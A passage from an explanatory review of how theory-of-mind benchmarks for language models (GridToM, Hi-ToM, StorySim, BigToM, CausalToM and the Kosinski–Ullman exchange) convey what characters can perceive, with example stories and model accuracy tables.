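The question is which room yellow thinks white is in. In the false-belief version, yellow closes the green door in step 2, misses white's move and still thinks white is in the red room. In the true-belief control, yellow leaves the door open, sees the move and knows that white is in the purple room. In each version, the caption states whether yellow can therefore see everything or nothing outside the green room.

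Li and colleagues made 1,296 such items by combining 27 maps with two starting positions, two starting directions, six orders of movement and the two door conditions.

What a character can see through an open door is still set by convention, however. In a real building, someone standing in a side room with the door open sees only part of the corridor and may not see a door further along the same wall. The 12 people who took the test seem to have noticed this. With the video alone, they answered 99.8% of the closed-door questions correctly but only 84.6% of the open-door ones. Li and colleagues, who had explained beforehand that closed doors block perception, attribute the errors partly to scenes that conflict with physical intuition, such as seeing everything through a doorway. With the captions added, accuracy on the open-door questions rose to 99.9%. The captions retell the whole story,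 so the sentence about what yellow can see may not account for all of the improvement, but it directly addresses what people had got wrong.

Some models did not benefit from that sentence. On the same questions, with captions and no video, Li and colleagues found this:

| Model | Door closed (false belief) | Door open (true belief) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 0% |
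| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 84.4% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would give 50%. Llama's score of zero means it named the old room every time, even though the caption said yellow could see everything outside. Doubao's perfect score shows that the text contained enough information to answer correctly. Li and colleagues suspect that the weaker models had learned the usual pattern of a false-belief story and applied it whether or not the door was open. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. But they show why the true-belief control is needed, since the closed-door scores alone would not have distinguished Llama from Doubao.

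The second-order questions are about where white believes yellow thinks white is, so white's view of the door matters as well. As white comes out of the red room, it sees whether the green door is open or closed and infers what yellow can see. Li and colleagues make that inference false by having yellow open or close the door at that moment, without white realising.

Two of the printed examples of the simpler, true-belief version appear to have their answers swapped. In one, white sees that the green door is open, so it should expect yellow to know that it went to the purple room, but the printed answer is red. The closed-door example has the opposite mistake. People given captions got at least 97.6% of these questions right, so the labels in the dataset are probably correct, but anyone who used the printed examples as a template would reproduce the error.

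### How big can a room be?

The assumption that people see what happens where they are holds only for small enough places. Sclar and colleagues give the counterexample that Anne can be in the USA without witnessing everything that happens there. They point out that all the datasets available to them in 2023 were versions of the Sally-Anne test, which involves no large distances.

The difficulty extends beyond this example because places are nested. Suppose Sally is in the hall while Anne moves the milk in the kitchen. If the rule is applied to rooms, only Anne is a witness. But both rooms are in the house, so applying the rule to the house makes Sally a witness too, and she no longer has a false belief. The rule gives consistent answers only if the designer picks one level of place and ignores all the others. ToMi does this implicitly by never mentioning anything larger than a room or a yard.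 If a writer added the sentence "The hall and the kitchen are in the same house", a program that looks for witnesses by following links between people and places, as Sclar and colleagues' does, could count everyone in the house as having seen the move.

The rule becomes less plausible even in places much smaller than a country. An example in Slater and colleagues' instructions has a break room, a cafeteria and a reception. In a real cafeteria at lunchtime, most people would not notice someone putting a laptop in a bag. The instructions state that anyone in a room observes everything that happens there, so the marked answers are still well defined. Without that instruction, the answers would be much more doubtful for a story set in a cafeteria than for one set in a small kitchen.

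Sclar and colleagues suggest two ways to improve how a program identifies witnesses. It could use common-sense knowledge about places, or it could give a language model the relevant part of the story and ask whether the person witnessed the event. They add that testing either would require new datasets with more varied events and settings. Saying how far apart people are and which way they are facing would also help, though doing this for every event would soon clutter the story with spatial detail.

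### Houses in three dimensions

A benchmark set in a simulated three-dimensional house can still decide who saw what by looking up which room each character was in, even though the program that draws the house has to place every wall and cupboard.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) places two or more AI agents in a simulated home, bars each from certain rooms, limits the messages they can send, and sets them a joint task, such as putting a bowl on a particular table. A file lists the furniture in every room, giving the same kind of information as the sentence "The basket is in the front yard". Before a task is accepted, a planning program checks that the agents can complete it and can acquire the knowledge it requires. The program counts a fact as observable by an agent if the agent is in the room where the fact holds.

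Juneja and colleagues also checked by hand whether their rooms kept information separate, and designers of written stories could usefully do the same. They looked at 50 randomly chosen tasks to see whether the agent that was supposed to depend on others for a fact could have gone to look for itself. In 49, that agent was barred from the room. In the other, both agents could enter the room with the relevant furniture, so the task did not require the reasoning it was meant to test. The check covers who may enter a room, but an agent barred from a kitchen might still see into it from the doorway.

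Some of these tasks also break the assumption that whoever causes a change sees it. In 48 of the 300, an object in one room operates something in another, as a switch in the hall might control a heater in the bedroom. The agent that uses the switch is then not in the witness set for the change. If Anne could move the marble by pressing a button in the garden, a generator that automatically updated the mover's belief would give her knowledge she did not have.

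Video can also leave it unclear what a character saw. MMToM-QA, a 2024 benchmark, shows a person searching for everyday objects at home, and Li and colleagues object that the video alone does not reveal whether the person saw a particular plate. Yin, Hong and colleagues (2026) write in *SpatialToM* that MMToM-QA and a related benchmark, MuMA-ToM, rely on recorded locations together with rules about access.

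Yin and colleagues instead compute what each character can see. Their benchmark has 1,172 questions set in VirtualHome, a household simulator. For each moment, their program uses the position of a character's camera, the depth of the scene and the outline of each object to work out what was in the character's field of view and what was hidden behind something else. It keeps a dated history of what each character has seen and computes the answers from that. A character can therefore miss something in the same room by facing the wrong way, or see something in the next room through a doorway.

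This precision allows finer distinctions. In one example, an observer has seen four books and its partner only two, so when the partner asks for "the book on the table", the observer must work out which books the partner knows about. In another kind of question, the observer moves one of several similar objects while the partner may or may not be watching. Even a partner who sees the move may not know which object moved. A written story that says "Sally sees Anne move a cup" would leave the same doubt if there were three identical cups on the shelf.

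The drawback is that test-takers must now work all this out from the pictures. Yin and colleagues check that what the observer has seen is enough to support each answer, so the questions are fair, but they are also harder to interpret visually. When they gave models accurate records of the physical scene, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 87.1%. Much of the original shortfall therefore came from misreading the scene, which a test of belief is not mainly meant to measure. Even with the records, the models had trouble when the right conclusion was that the other character could not be sure.

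## Stating the rules, or stating who saw what

A writer can state what the characters can perceive, which spares the reader most of the work of visualizing the scene. Some benchmarks do this with general rules, such as "people in the same room see everything that happens there". Others add a sentence to the story for each event, such as "Noor did not see the swap".

### One story in three versions

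Take a short story with two rooms:

1. Mira and Tom are in the office, which has a desk and a cabinet.
2. Mira puts a key in the desk drawer and shuts it.
3. Mira goes into the corridor.
4. Tom moves the key to the cabinet.

Where does Mira think the key is? The intended answer is the drawer, and a designer can support it to different degrees:

| Version | Text added | What the model still has to work out |
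|---|---|---|
| Presence only | None | That being in another room stops Mira from seeing; where she is at line 4; that she missed the move; what she therefore believes |
| Rule list | "People in the same room see everything that happens there. People in different rooms cannot see each other." | Where Mira is at line 4; that she missed the move; what she therefore believes |
| Per-event sentence | "Mira does not see Tom move the key." | What Mira believes, given that she missed the move |

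The rule list gives the model a premise for inferring who saw each event, but the model must still make that inference. The per-event sentence states who saw the event, so the model only has to infer what Mira believes from what she saw. All three versions still rely on the assumptions that Mira's belief persists and that nobody tells her about the move.

A sentence stating who saw a particular event can describe cases that a room rule excludes. If line 4 continued "and Mira sees this through the glass door", the story would become a true-belief control without changing anyone's movements. That sentence would contradict the rule list, so to create the same control under those rules, the designer would have to keep Mira in the office.

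When the questions are about nested beliefs, stating rules takes fewer sentences than stating who saw what. "Mira does not see Tom move the key" leaves open whether Tom knows that she missed it, so the story needs another sentence before a second-order question can be answered. With five characters, there are five questions about who saw an event and another twenty about whether one character knows that another saw it. A short list of rules can settle all of them if the characters know the rules too.

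### Hi-ToM's four assumptions

Hi-ToM is a benchmark with questions up to the fourth order, and it uses a rule list. He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HI-TOM*, describe stories in which five characters enter a room and leave it one at a time, each with a chance to move an object before going. In half of the stories, characters also talk about the object afterwards, and what they say is meant to deceive. He and colleagues attach the same note to every story. Its four numbered assumptions, paraphrased here, are:

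1. A character witnesses everything that happens in a room before leaving it.
2. A character can infer what another one thinks only if they have been in the same room or have communicated, publicly or privately.
3. Characters tend to lie, and telling a lie does not change the speaker's own belief. A listener tends to trust a speaker who left the room later than the listener did. Everyone knows the order in which people left.
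4. People who talk privately know that nobody else hears them, and they know that everyone hears a public claim.

The trust rule in the third assumption is sensible because someone who stayed longer may have seen a move that someone who left earlier missed. But under the same assumption, characters tend to lie, which would be a good reason to trust nobody. A reader has to set that reason aside and decide whom to trust by the order in which the characters left.

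One of the printed examples, without its distractors, goes like this:

1. William, Jack, Charlotte, Noah and Hannah are in the hall, and the carrot is in the red basket.
2. William leaves, then Jack, then Charlotte. None of them touches the carrot.
3. Noah moves the carrot to the green envelope and leaves.
4. Hannah moves it back to the red basket and leaves.
5. All five go into the waiting room.
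6. Charlotte claims publicly that the carrot is in the green envelope.
7. Hannah tells Charlotte privately that it is in the blue container.

The assumptions give these first-order beliefs:

| Character | On leaving the hall | After Charlotte's claim | After Hannah's remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| William | red basket | green envelope | green envelope |
| Jack | red basket | green envelope | green envelope |
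| Charlotte | red basket | red basket | blue container |
| Noah | green envelope | green envelope | green envelope |
| Hannah | red basket | red basket | red basket |

William and Jack left before Charlotte, so they believe her. Noah and Hannah left after her, so they don't, although Noah already thought the carrot was in the envelope. Charlotte doesn't believe her own claim, but she believes Hannah, who left last.

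The question is where Charlotte thinks Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is. William heard Charlotte's claim and had left before her, so he believes it. The others all know this, because the claim was public and everyone knows who left when. The answer is therefore the green envelope. Hannah's private remark affects only Charlotte's own belief about the carrot, so a model that answered "blue container" would have given that first-order belief.

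In the body of their paper, He and colleagues also assume that speakers expect all their listeners to believe them. The note attached to the stories omits this assumption, which can change an answer. Suppose a model is asked, just after line 6, where Charlotte thinks Hannah thinks the carrot is. If speakers always expect to be believed, the answer is the green envelope. But on the four printed assumptions, Charlotte knows that Hannah, who left later, won't believe her, so the answer should be the red basket, the last place where both of them saw the carrot. If the program that computes the answers uses the extra assumption, a model that follows the note exactly will get such questions wrong.

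The first assumption is also incomplete, since it covers what people see before they leave but not what they see afterwards. In one recorded mistake, GPT-4 reasoned that a character could still witness a move in the room he had left. He et al. class this as a failure of common sense, which seems fair, but the note does not rule out that a character could see events in a room after leaving it. In another recorded mistake, a model argued that the listener had no reason to doubt a private remark because nobody else could hear it. The model had used the rule about who hears a remark to decide whether the listener believes it, which depends on who left later.

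In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 answered about 59% of the questions correctly. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) points out that guessing would give about 7%, because each question has 15 answer choices. He et al. also calculated a stricter score, which counts an answer as correct only if the model also answered all the lower-order questions about the same story correctly. That score fell from nearly perfect on questions about reality to nearly zero on fourth-order questions. GPT-4 often seemed to simplify the question, since 72% of its second-order answers matched its first-order answers, while the correct answers matched in only 31% of cases.

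Those scores are now out of date. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) presents RecToM, a method that has a model reconstruct each character's perspective in turn, and tests it on 400 Hi-ToM questions with GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash and two models with downloadable weights. The lowest accuracy at any order was 97.5%, or two mistakes in 80 questions. Current models can therefore apply Hi-ToM's conventions almost perfectly when a method guides them through the steps, but this is weaker evidence about what they do unaided.

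A model may also score well on the fourth-order questions without tracking four layers of belief. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) reports an audit of how many layers each question needs, counting a layer only if a distinct event in the story supports it. Of 120 fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, only three needed all four layers, and all three came from stories in which characters make claims. The average was about two layers. The most common reason a question needed fewer than four was that one character's perspective was already contained in another's.

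In the carrot question, for example, the claim was public, so removing Charlotte, Jack and Hannah leaves "Where does William think the carrot is?", which has the same answer. Something similar happens when nobody talks and everyone starts in the same room. The last event that all the named characters witnessed is then the last one before the first of them left, so a reader can answer a question of any order by finding which of them left first and where the object was at that moment. The simple observation rule makes the answers easy to compute, but it also makes many of the nested beliefs redundant.

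### One rule in twelve wordings

StorySim states both parts of the room rule in the prompt for its main experiments. When someone leaves a place, the characters still there can see where that person goes, and characters in different places cannot see each other. The prompt also states that everyone starts in the hallway and that there is enough information to answer every question.

*Language Models Might Not Understand You* describes how the stories work. The designer writes a "storyboard", which fixes a few key events, and the program fills in the rest at random. In the basic first-order story, eight characters move among six locations over 100 events. The important ones are:

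1. Bob and Alice meet in one location.
2. Alice goes to a second location while Bob is there to see her leave.
3. Other characters move around for a chosen number of events.
4. Alice goes to a third location without Bob seeing.

The question is where Bob thinks Alice is, and the answer is the second location. The second-order version adds Charlie, and the question becomes where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. Twelve students answered questions about 50 stories each and averaged 96%, so people can apply the rule reliably even in long, monotonous stories.

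Models had more trouble with second-order questions. The study gave GPT-4, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and several Qwen 3.5 models 100 stories. For each story, one question asked about belief, as above, and another asked, in effect, where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. The two questions have the same answer, but every model did better on the one about rooms. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4 differed by only nine percentage points on the belief question, though they were released roughly three years apart.

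The study presents this as a comparison between theory of mind and "world modelling", or keeping track of events, but the two questions also differ in how much they reveal about who saw what. The question about rooms points to the moment when Bob and Charlie both saw Alice leave, so the model only has to find it in the story. To answer the belief question, the model must first work out that this moment matters. Some of the gap may therefore come from perception inference, though it could also arise because only one of the questions mentions beliefs.

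To test whether the phrasing of the rules mattered, the study tried 12 versions of the prompt on GPT-4 and on DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, with 50 trials of each. Most versions made no significant difference. The large differences were usually due to the prompt chosen for the main experiments doing better than the others. This is reassuring about the exact wording, but it does not show how much the rules themselves help, because no version leaves them out. The twelfth version comes closest, explaining what people in the same place know about each other but omitting that people in different places cannot see each other. However, the study compared the versions by how often the models refused to answer, which would not reveal whether a model wrongly assumed that characters could see between rooms.

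Models sometimes failed to answer even when told that a question was answerable. GPT-4's most common failure in the main tests was to reply that it did not have enough information, while R1 more often ran out of space while retracing the characters' movements. Stating the rule also does little to help a model that loses track of who was where. When models gave a wrong location, it was most often the first place where the characters had met, an error that OpenAI's o3-mini made especially often on second-order questions.

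The study also used other settings, including one in which characters join and leave telephone calls. In one story, Georgia and Bob are both on a call with city hall, Georgia then joins a call with the bank, and Bob later calls the doctor. The model is asked who Bob thinks Georgia is talking to. Under StorySim's rule, Bob knows that she is talking to the bank. In real life, someone on a call may notice that another person has hung up but can't know whom they call next. The rule is generous for rooms and doors but implausible for telephones, so a reader is much less likely to guess it. GPT-4's accuracy was nevertheless similar across the settings in most conditions.

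### A separate sentence for what the character perceives

BigToM uses per-event sentences. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, designed it partly in response to ToMi, whose stories, they complain, do not clearly define what each character can perceive. Their solution is a causal template, a story outline with a separate slot for each step from event to action. They had GPT-4 fill the slots with one sentence each. For one story, slightly reworded, the result was:

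| Slot | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Context and desire | Noor, a barista, wants to make a cappuccino with oat milk. |
| First percept | She fills a pitcher with oat milk. |
| First belief (optional) | She believes the pitcher contains oat milk. |
| Event | A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk while Noor is busy. |
| Percept of the event | Noor sees the swap, *or* Noor does not see the swap. |
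| Question | Does Noor believe the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk? |

Changing only whether the character sees the event turns a false-belief story into its true-belief control. Noor is in the coffee shop in both versions, so a rule that people see whatever happens around them would give the wrong answer in the version where she misses the swap.

Characters in BigToM can also taste, hear, smell, feel or read about changes, as well as see them. The 200 completed templates cover 154 kinds of change, from water levels to the tuning of an instrument. Gandhi and colleagues combined the slots in 25 ways to make 5,000 test items. They estimate that about 3% contain commonsense errors, some of them in the sentence about awareness. In one printed story, a hiker does not notice the dense fog that has rolled in on his trail. That sentence makes his belief clear, but a reader may find it implausible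 that he missed the fog.

Gandhi and colleagues call a question "forward belief" when the story states what the character perceived, because the reader reasons forward from that perception. They also wrote "backward belief" questions, which leave out what the character perceived and describe what the character does next. In one story, Mei believes that an oyster on the seabed contains a pearl. An octopus opens the oyster, which is empty, and swims away. Mei then dives to collect the oyster. The reader has to infer from the dive that she did not see the octopus open it and still expects a pearl.

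This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison between stating access and leaving it out. GPT-4's scores in 2023, without a worked example in the prompt, were:

| Story | True belief | False belief | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percept stated, first belief omitted | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Percept stated, first belief included | 91% | 99% | 90% |
| Percept replaced by an action, first belief omitted | 86% | 53% | 40% |
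| Percept replaced by an action, first belief included | 62% | 77% | 40% |

On the "both correct" measure, which a model cannot pass by always naming the original state, GPT-4's score fell by 50 points or more when the story left out what the character perceived. That omission doesn't account for the whole drop, because the reader also has to interpret an action, which can be ambiguous. For example, Mei will presumably see that the oyster is open when she reaches it, and she might have dived for some other reason.

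People found these questions difficult too. The 20 participants, who saw the version that includes the first belief, got 82% of the backward true-belief questions right and 72% of the false-belief ones. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable uncertainty about whether the character had learned of the change. That seems right, so a model's lower score on these questions partly measures how often its assumption about what the character learned matches the template's.

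Stating what a character saw was not enough for every model. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered 82% of the true-belief questions correctly when the story said only that the character saw the change, but 27% when the story also included the character's earlier belief. It evidently tended to repeat the belief it had just read, even though a later sentence described the character seeing the change that made that belief outdated. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude showed the same pattern.

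By January 2026, stating what the character perceived had made most of BigToM easy even for small models. *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests only the backward-belief questions because small models already score close to the maximum on the others. Even with an altered sampling method, the very small Qwen3-1.7B reached at most 64.5% on the backward false-belief questions, and its written reasoning sometimes confused what was true with what the character believed.

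### How a model uses a sentence about who can see whom

These scores show that a sentence about access can change a model's answers, but they don't show how. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism inside models, using a set of very simple stories called CausalToM. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Some versions add two sentences stating that Bob can observe Carla's actions and that Carla cannot observe his. The question might be what Bob believes the cup contains.

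The answer is coffee with those sentences and "unknown" without them. A reader used to ToMi would expect the opposite default, since Bob and Carla are in the same place and would therefore see each other's actions. CausalToM can reverse this default because each prompt also includes instructions stating that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, and that the model should reply "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. The stories thus combine a list of rules with explicit statements about who can observe whom. "Bob can observe Carla's actions" also covers everything Carla does, rather than a single event.

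No character in these stories has a false belief, because nothing changes after the containers are filled. Bob either knows about the coffee or doesn't. CausalToM therefore tests whether a model can work out who knows what, which is simpler than working out that someone holds an outdated belief.

Prakash and colleagues mainly studied Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Like other language models, it splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, which it updates in each of its 80 layers. Each update can use information from earlier tokens. To find out what a list represents, the researchers ran the model on two slightly different stories, copied that list from one run into the other, and checked how the answer changed. They did this for 80 pairs of stories at each layer.

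They found that the model repeatedly uses a procedure they call a lookback. It places a tag beside some information early in the text and a copy of the tag later on. When the later copy matches the earlier one, the model retrieves the information. For the question "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?", this happens twice:

1. The model tags Bob as the first character, the bottle as the first object and beer as the first drink.
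2. It copies the tags for Bob and the bottle to the word "beer".
3. At the end of the question, the tags for Bob and the bottle match those at "beer", and the model retrieves the tag "first drink".
4. That tag leads it back to the word "beer", which it gives as the answer.

One experiment gives particularly clear evidence that the model stores a position before it retrieves a word. The answer to the original story was coffee, the second drink mentioned, and the answer to the other story was tea, the first drink mentioned. When the researchers copied the numbers at the final token from the other story into the original at layers between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. After layer 56, copying them produced "tea", because by then the model had retrieved the word itself.

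A sentence about who can observe whom adds another lookback. To find it, Prakash and colleagues took stories in which the character could not observe the other's actions, so that the answer was "unknown", and copied in numbers from stories in which the character could. They recorded where this made the model name the drink:

| Where they copied the numbers | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
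| Sentences about observing | 10 to 23 |
| Question and answer | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, changing either place alone had no effect, but changing both did. This would make sense if the model had put a tag in the sentence about observing and a copy in the question, and needed them to match, because changing only one would make the match fail. Once they match, the model retrieves something that lets it answer as though Bob knew what Carla had done. Prakash and colleagues think this is the tag for Carla, which would lead the model to the coffee, but they call this last step speculative because it can't be settled using stories with two characters.

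The experiments are good evidence that the model connects the access sentence to the events it describes, at least in stories where the model answers correctly, which were the only ones used. Similar patterns appeared in a larger Llama model and in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Some of the experiments also worked on BigToM, where the stories do include false beliefs. There, changing the percept sentence affected the answer up to layer 17, and changing the question affected it after layer 26. But the mechanism starts from a sentence that already states who can see whom, so it does not explain how a model would work that out from a description of rooms and doors.

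### What the accuracy figures can be compared for

Prakash and colleagues also measured accuracy with and without the sentences about observing. It would be easy to conclude from the results that explicit access makes a story harder:

| Model | Without the sentences | With the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
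| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |

Of the 15 models they tested, only the largest did better with the sentences. But besides giving more help, the sentences change the right answers. Without them, a model can succeed by reporting what each character put in their own container and replying "unknown" to everything else. With them, it has to combine one character's knowledge with another's actions and account for who can observe whom, since Bob can observe Carla but she cannot observe him. When the researchers added a third character, object and drink, the three models they had studied closely still succeeded without the sentences, but none consistently succeeded with them.

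A fair test would keep the correct answer fixed and change only how the text supports it, as in the three versions of Mira's story. None of the four benchmark papers does this. Hi-ToM includes its note with every story, all of StorySim's prompts contain some form of the room rule, and BigToM replaces the missing percept with an action. In the closest human evidence, people did better on GridToM's open-door questions when they also had captions, but that comparison did not isolate the effect of the sentence about access either.

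Running all three versions, with matching true-belief controls, would help locate a model's mistakes. If a model answers correctly only once it has the rule list, it was probably missing the convention. If it needs the per-event sentence, it has trouble inferring who saw the event, perhaps because it lost track of where people were. If it fails even with that sentence, the likely problem is the step from perception to belief. Success with the per-event sentence is harder to interpret, because "does not see" may cue the model to answer with the old location.

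## Access that depends on materials, labels and everyday knowledge

Many stories don't say what the character saw or give a rule about seeing. They mention a glass jar, a label or a sealed packet, and the reader has to know what a person can find out from it. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether a language model that gets this wrong has failed to understand other people or only how packaging works.

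### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

Perner, Wimmer and Susan Leekam introduced the unexpected-contents test in 1987. The experimenter shows a child a container with something surprising in it, such as a crayon box full of sweets, and asks what a person who hasn't looked inside will think it contains. The other person is wrong because the outside of the box is misleading and they can't see through it, not because someone moved the contents while they were away.

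Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave models 20 new stories of this kind and 20 in which an object changes place. One of them, in its original version and slightly reworded, goes like this:

1. A bag is full of popcorn and has no chocolate in it.
2. The label on the bag says "chocolate".
3. Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before.
4. She cannot see what is inside.
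5. She reads the label.

Line 4 rules out one source of information. The reader assumes that Sam can read, that labels are usually accurate, and that nobody has warned her about this one. She should therefore believe that the bag contains chocolate.

The models had to complete sentences about Sam. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, gave "chocolate" a 99% probability of completing "She believes that the bag is full of". It gave "popcorn" 100% when the sentence described Sam opening the bag and looking in. Kosinski argued from results like these that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language.

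### Ullman's alterations

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied by changing a few facts in the story so that Sam would no longer have any reason to believe the label. The same model then had to complete two sentences, one about what Sam believes and one saying that she is delighted with her find because she loves eating a certain food:

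| Alteration | What Sam perceives or knows | Answer about her belief | Answer about what she loves eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is made of transparent plastic | She can see the popcorn | chocolate, 95% | popcorn, 58% |
| Sam cannot read | She learns nothing from the label and cannot see inside | chocolate, 98% | chocolate, 78% |
| A friend has told her that the bag contains popcorn, and she believes the friend | She knows about the popcorn from the friend | chocolate, 97% | chocolate, 81% |
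| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | She knows about the popcorn from her own actions | chocolate, 87% | chocolate, 63% |

The alterations differ in how much the reader has to infer. In the transparent-bag story, the reader must infer that Sam sees the popcorn while reading the label. The story about the friend requires much less inference because it states that Sam believes what the friend said, so ignorance of materials can't explain the model's mistake there. Ullman found that the model's answers depended heavily on whether Sam read the label at the end of the story, which suggests that the most recent mention of chocolate strongly influenced them.

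The story in which Sam cannot read is a flawed test item because she has no information about the bag's contents, so neither food is a correct completion. Ullman allows for this by saying that she should at least not believe the bag contains chocolate, but an answer like "something she can't identify" hardly fits the sentence the model has to finish.

The result for the transparent bag is also less stable than one might expect from the 95%. Ullman first reported that the model got both sentences wrong, then traced the second error to an extra space before "Sam finds the bag". The model's more likely completion for the food Sam loves was "chocolate" with the extra space and "popcorn" with normal spacing. An answer that depends on a space is weak evidence of either understanding or a specific misunderstanding.

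Ullman altered one of the moved-object stories too. In it, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves, and John comes home. Ullman replaced the containers with a glass chest and a transparent plastic box, so that John could see the cat when he came in. The model still gave a 94% probability that John would think the cat was in the chest. It made a similar mistake when the cat sat on the containers instead of in them, and when the cat's tail stuck out of an opaque box. It also gave a 99% probability that Mark would think the cat was still in its original place, although he had moved it himself.

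Like Sally when she returns in ToM-bAbI, John can see into the containers. ToM-bAbI treats all containers as transparent by convention, while this story mentions the glass. But Ullman kept a sentence from the original saying that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. This is still true, since John missed the move, but a reader could easily take it to mean that he doesn't know where the cat is.

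Ullman argues that a few failures of this kind should count for more than a high average score. A machine that answers a hundred small multiplications correctly and then fails on 213 × 261 has probably memorised answers without learning to multiply. The comparison is persuasive if people find the altered stories as clear as the originals, but Ullman did not test whether they do.

### Kosinski's controls and two objections

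Kosinski revised the study during 2023, after Ullman's paper, and published it in 2024. The new version had three true-belief controls for each story. For the bag of popcorn, they were:

- **Open container.** Sam opens the bag and looks inside before reading the label.
- **Correct label.** The label says "popcorn".
- **Informed protagonist.** A cousin phones Sam to tell her what is in the bag, and Sam believes the cousin.

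Kosinski also wrote a reversed version of each story, with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. Each task then had eight versions with two prompts each, and a model solved the task only if it answered all 16 prompts correctly. GPT-4 solved 75% of the 40 tasks, about the same share that six-year-olds solve in ordinary false-belief tests. It solved 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the moved-object tasks. Text-davinci-003 solved 20%, though it had scored 90% on the original stories without controls, so Ullman was right to doubt that its success was robust.

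None of these controls requires the reader to infer from a material what a character can see. The open-container story states that Sam looks inside, whereas in Ullman's transparent-bag story the reader must infer that she can see in. The revised false-belief stories are also more explicit. Sam "doesn't open the bag and doesn't look inside", and John and Mark now close the basket and the box. GPT-4 could therefore pass all of Kosinski's versions and still fail Ullman's.

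Kosinski objected that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks, so the eight failures did not show how often models fail. He also argued that a model might fail a story about a transparent container because it lacks the concept of transparency. He compared this to an intelligence-test question that underprivileged children got wrong because they had never come across the word "regatta".

### The alterations on a larger scale

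Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, answered the first objection by applying Ullman's alterations to all of Kosinski's original stories wherever they fitted. Their set has 183 examples, 110 about unexpected contents and 73 about moved objects. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner.

In the moved-object stories, GPT-4 got 97.5% of the original false-belief items right, and 83.3% of those in which someone told the protagonist about the move. It got none right when the containers were transparent or when the object was on them instead of in them. An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two changes. Each type of story has only about 15 examples on average, but a drop from two-thirds to zero is hard to explain by chance.

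GPT-4 probably had a stronger tendency than its predecessor to name the old location, rather than a poorer understanding of glass. That tendency would help with false-belief stories, where newer models had improved, and hurt in stories where the protagonist can see the truth.

Shapira and colleagues offer two possible reasons for this tendency. First, people rarely write down what is obvious, so text in which a character looks at something and judges it correctly may be uncommon in training data. Second, developers train chat models to be helpful, which may lead the models to treat every detail in a prompt as important, including a false label on a transparent jar. The second reason resembles Schidelko and Rakoczy's explanation of why children fail true-belief stories, which is that they suspect a trick when the answer seems too obvious.

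### Which inference goes wrong

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) addressed Kosinski's second objection with a different kind of experiment in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They took the transparent-container stories from Shapira and colleagues and added short phrases that each spelled out one inference a reader would normally make. If a phrase improved a model's answers, the model had probably not been making that inference. SCALPEL stands for Selective Comparison of Adversarial Linguistic Prompts to Explain Lacunae.

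In one story, Anna finds a transparent container labeled "jam" but full of ice cream. She reads the label and is delighted. The model must choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam, and the answer scored as correct is ice cream, because she can see it. Pi and colleagues used 14 such stories and collected 20 answers to each, or 280 answers per model for every version. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

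| Change to the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the container is "transparent") | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container before reading the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

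Adding a statement that anyone could see inside the container made no difference, and GPT-4's score stayed the same to two decimal places. Saying that Anna looked at the container roughly doubled GPT-4's score, but both models still chose the label more often than the contents. Performance improved greatly only when the story added that she recognised what was inside, and then mainly for GPT-4.

That last version is also longer, mentions Anna's state of mind and puts more words between the label and the question. To check whether any of these features raised the score, Pi and colleagues ran two more versions on GPT-4. When Anna looked at the container and recognised what it *said*, the score was 27%. When she looked and "visualized" what was inside, it was 56%. So length and a mention of her mental state may have helped, but they can't account for the 90% score. The improvement appeared in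 13 of the 14 stories.

These results count against Kosinski's suggestion about transparency, at least for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are newer than the model Ullman tested. If the models had only lacked the concept, telling them that anyone could see inside should have helped. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, still cite the experiment as evidence that many errors come from a limited model of the world, since language models have never seen a transparent bag. They are right that spelling out the missing steps removed many errors, but their example is the step from transparency to visible contents, and Pi and colleagues found that spelling out that step made no difference.

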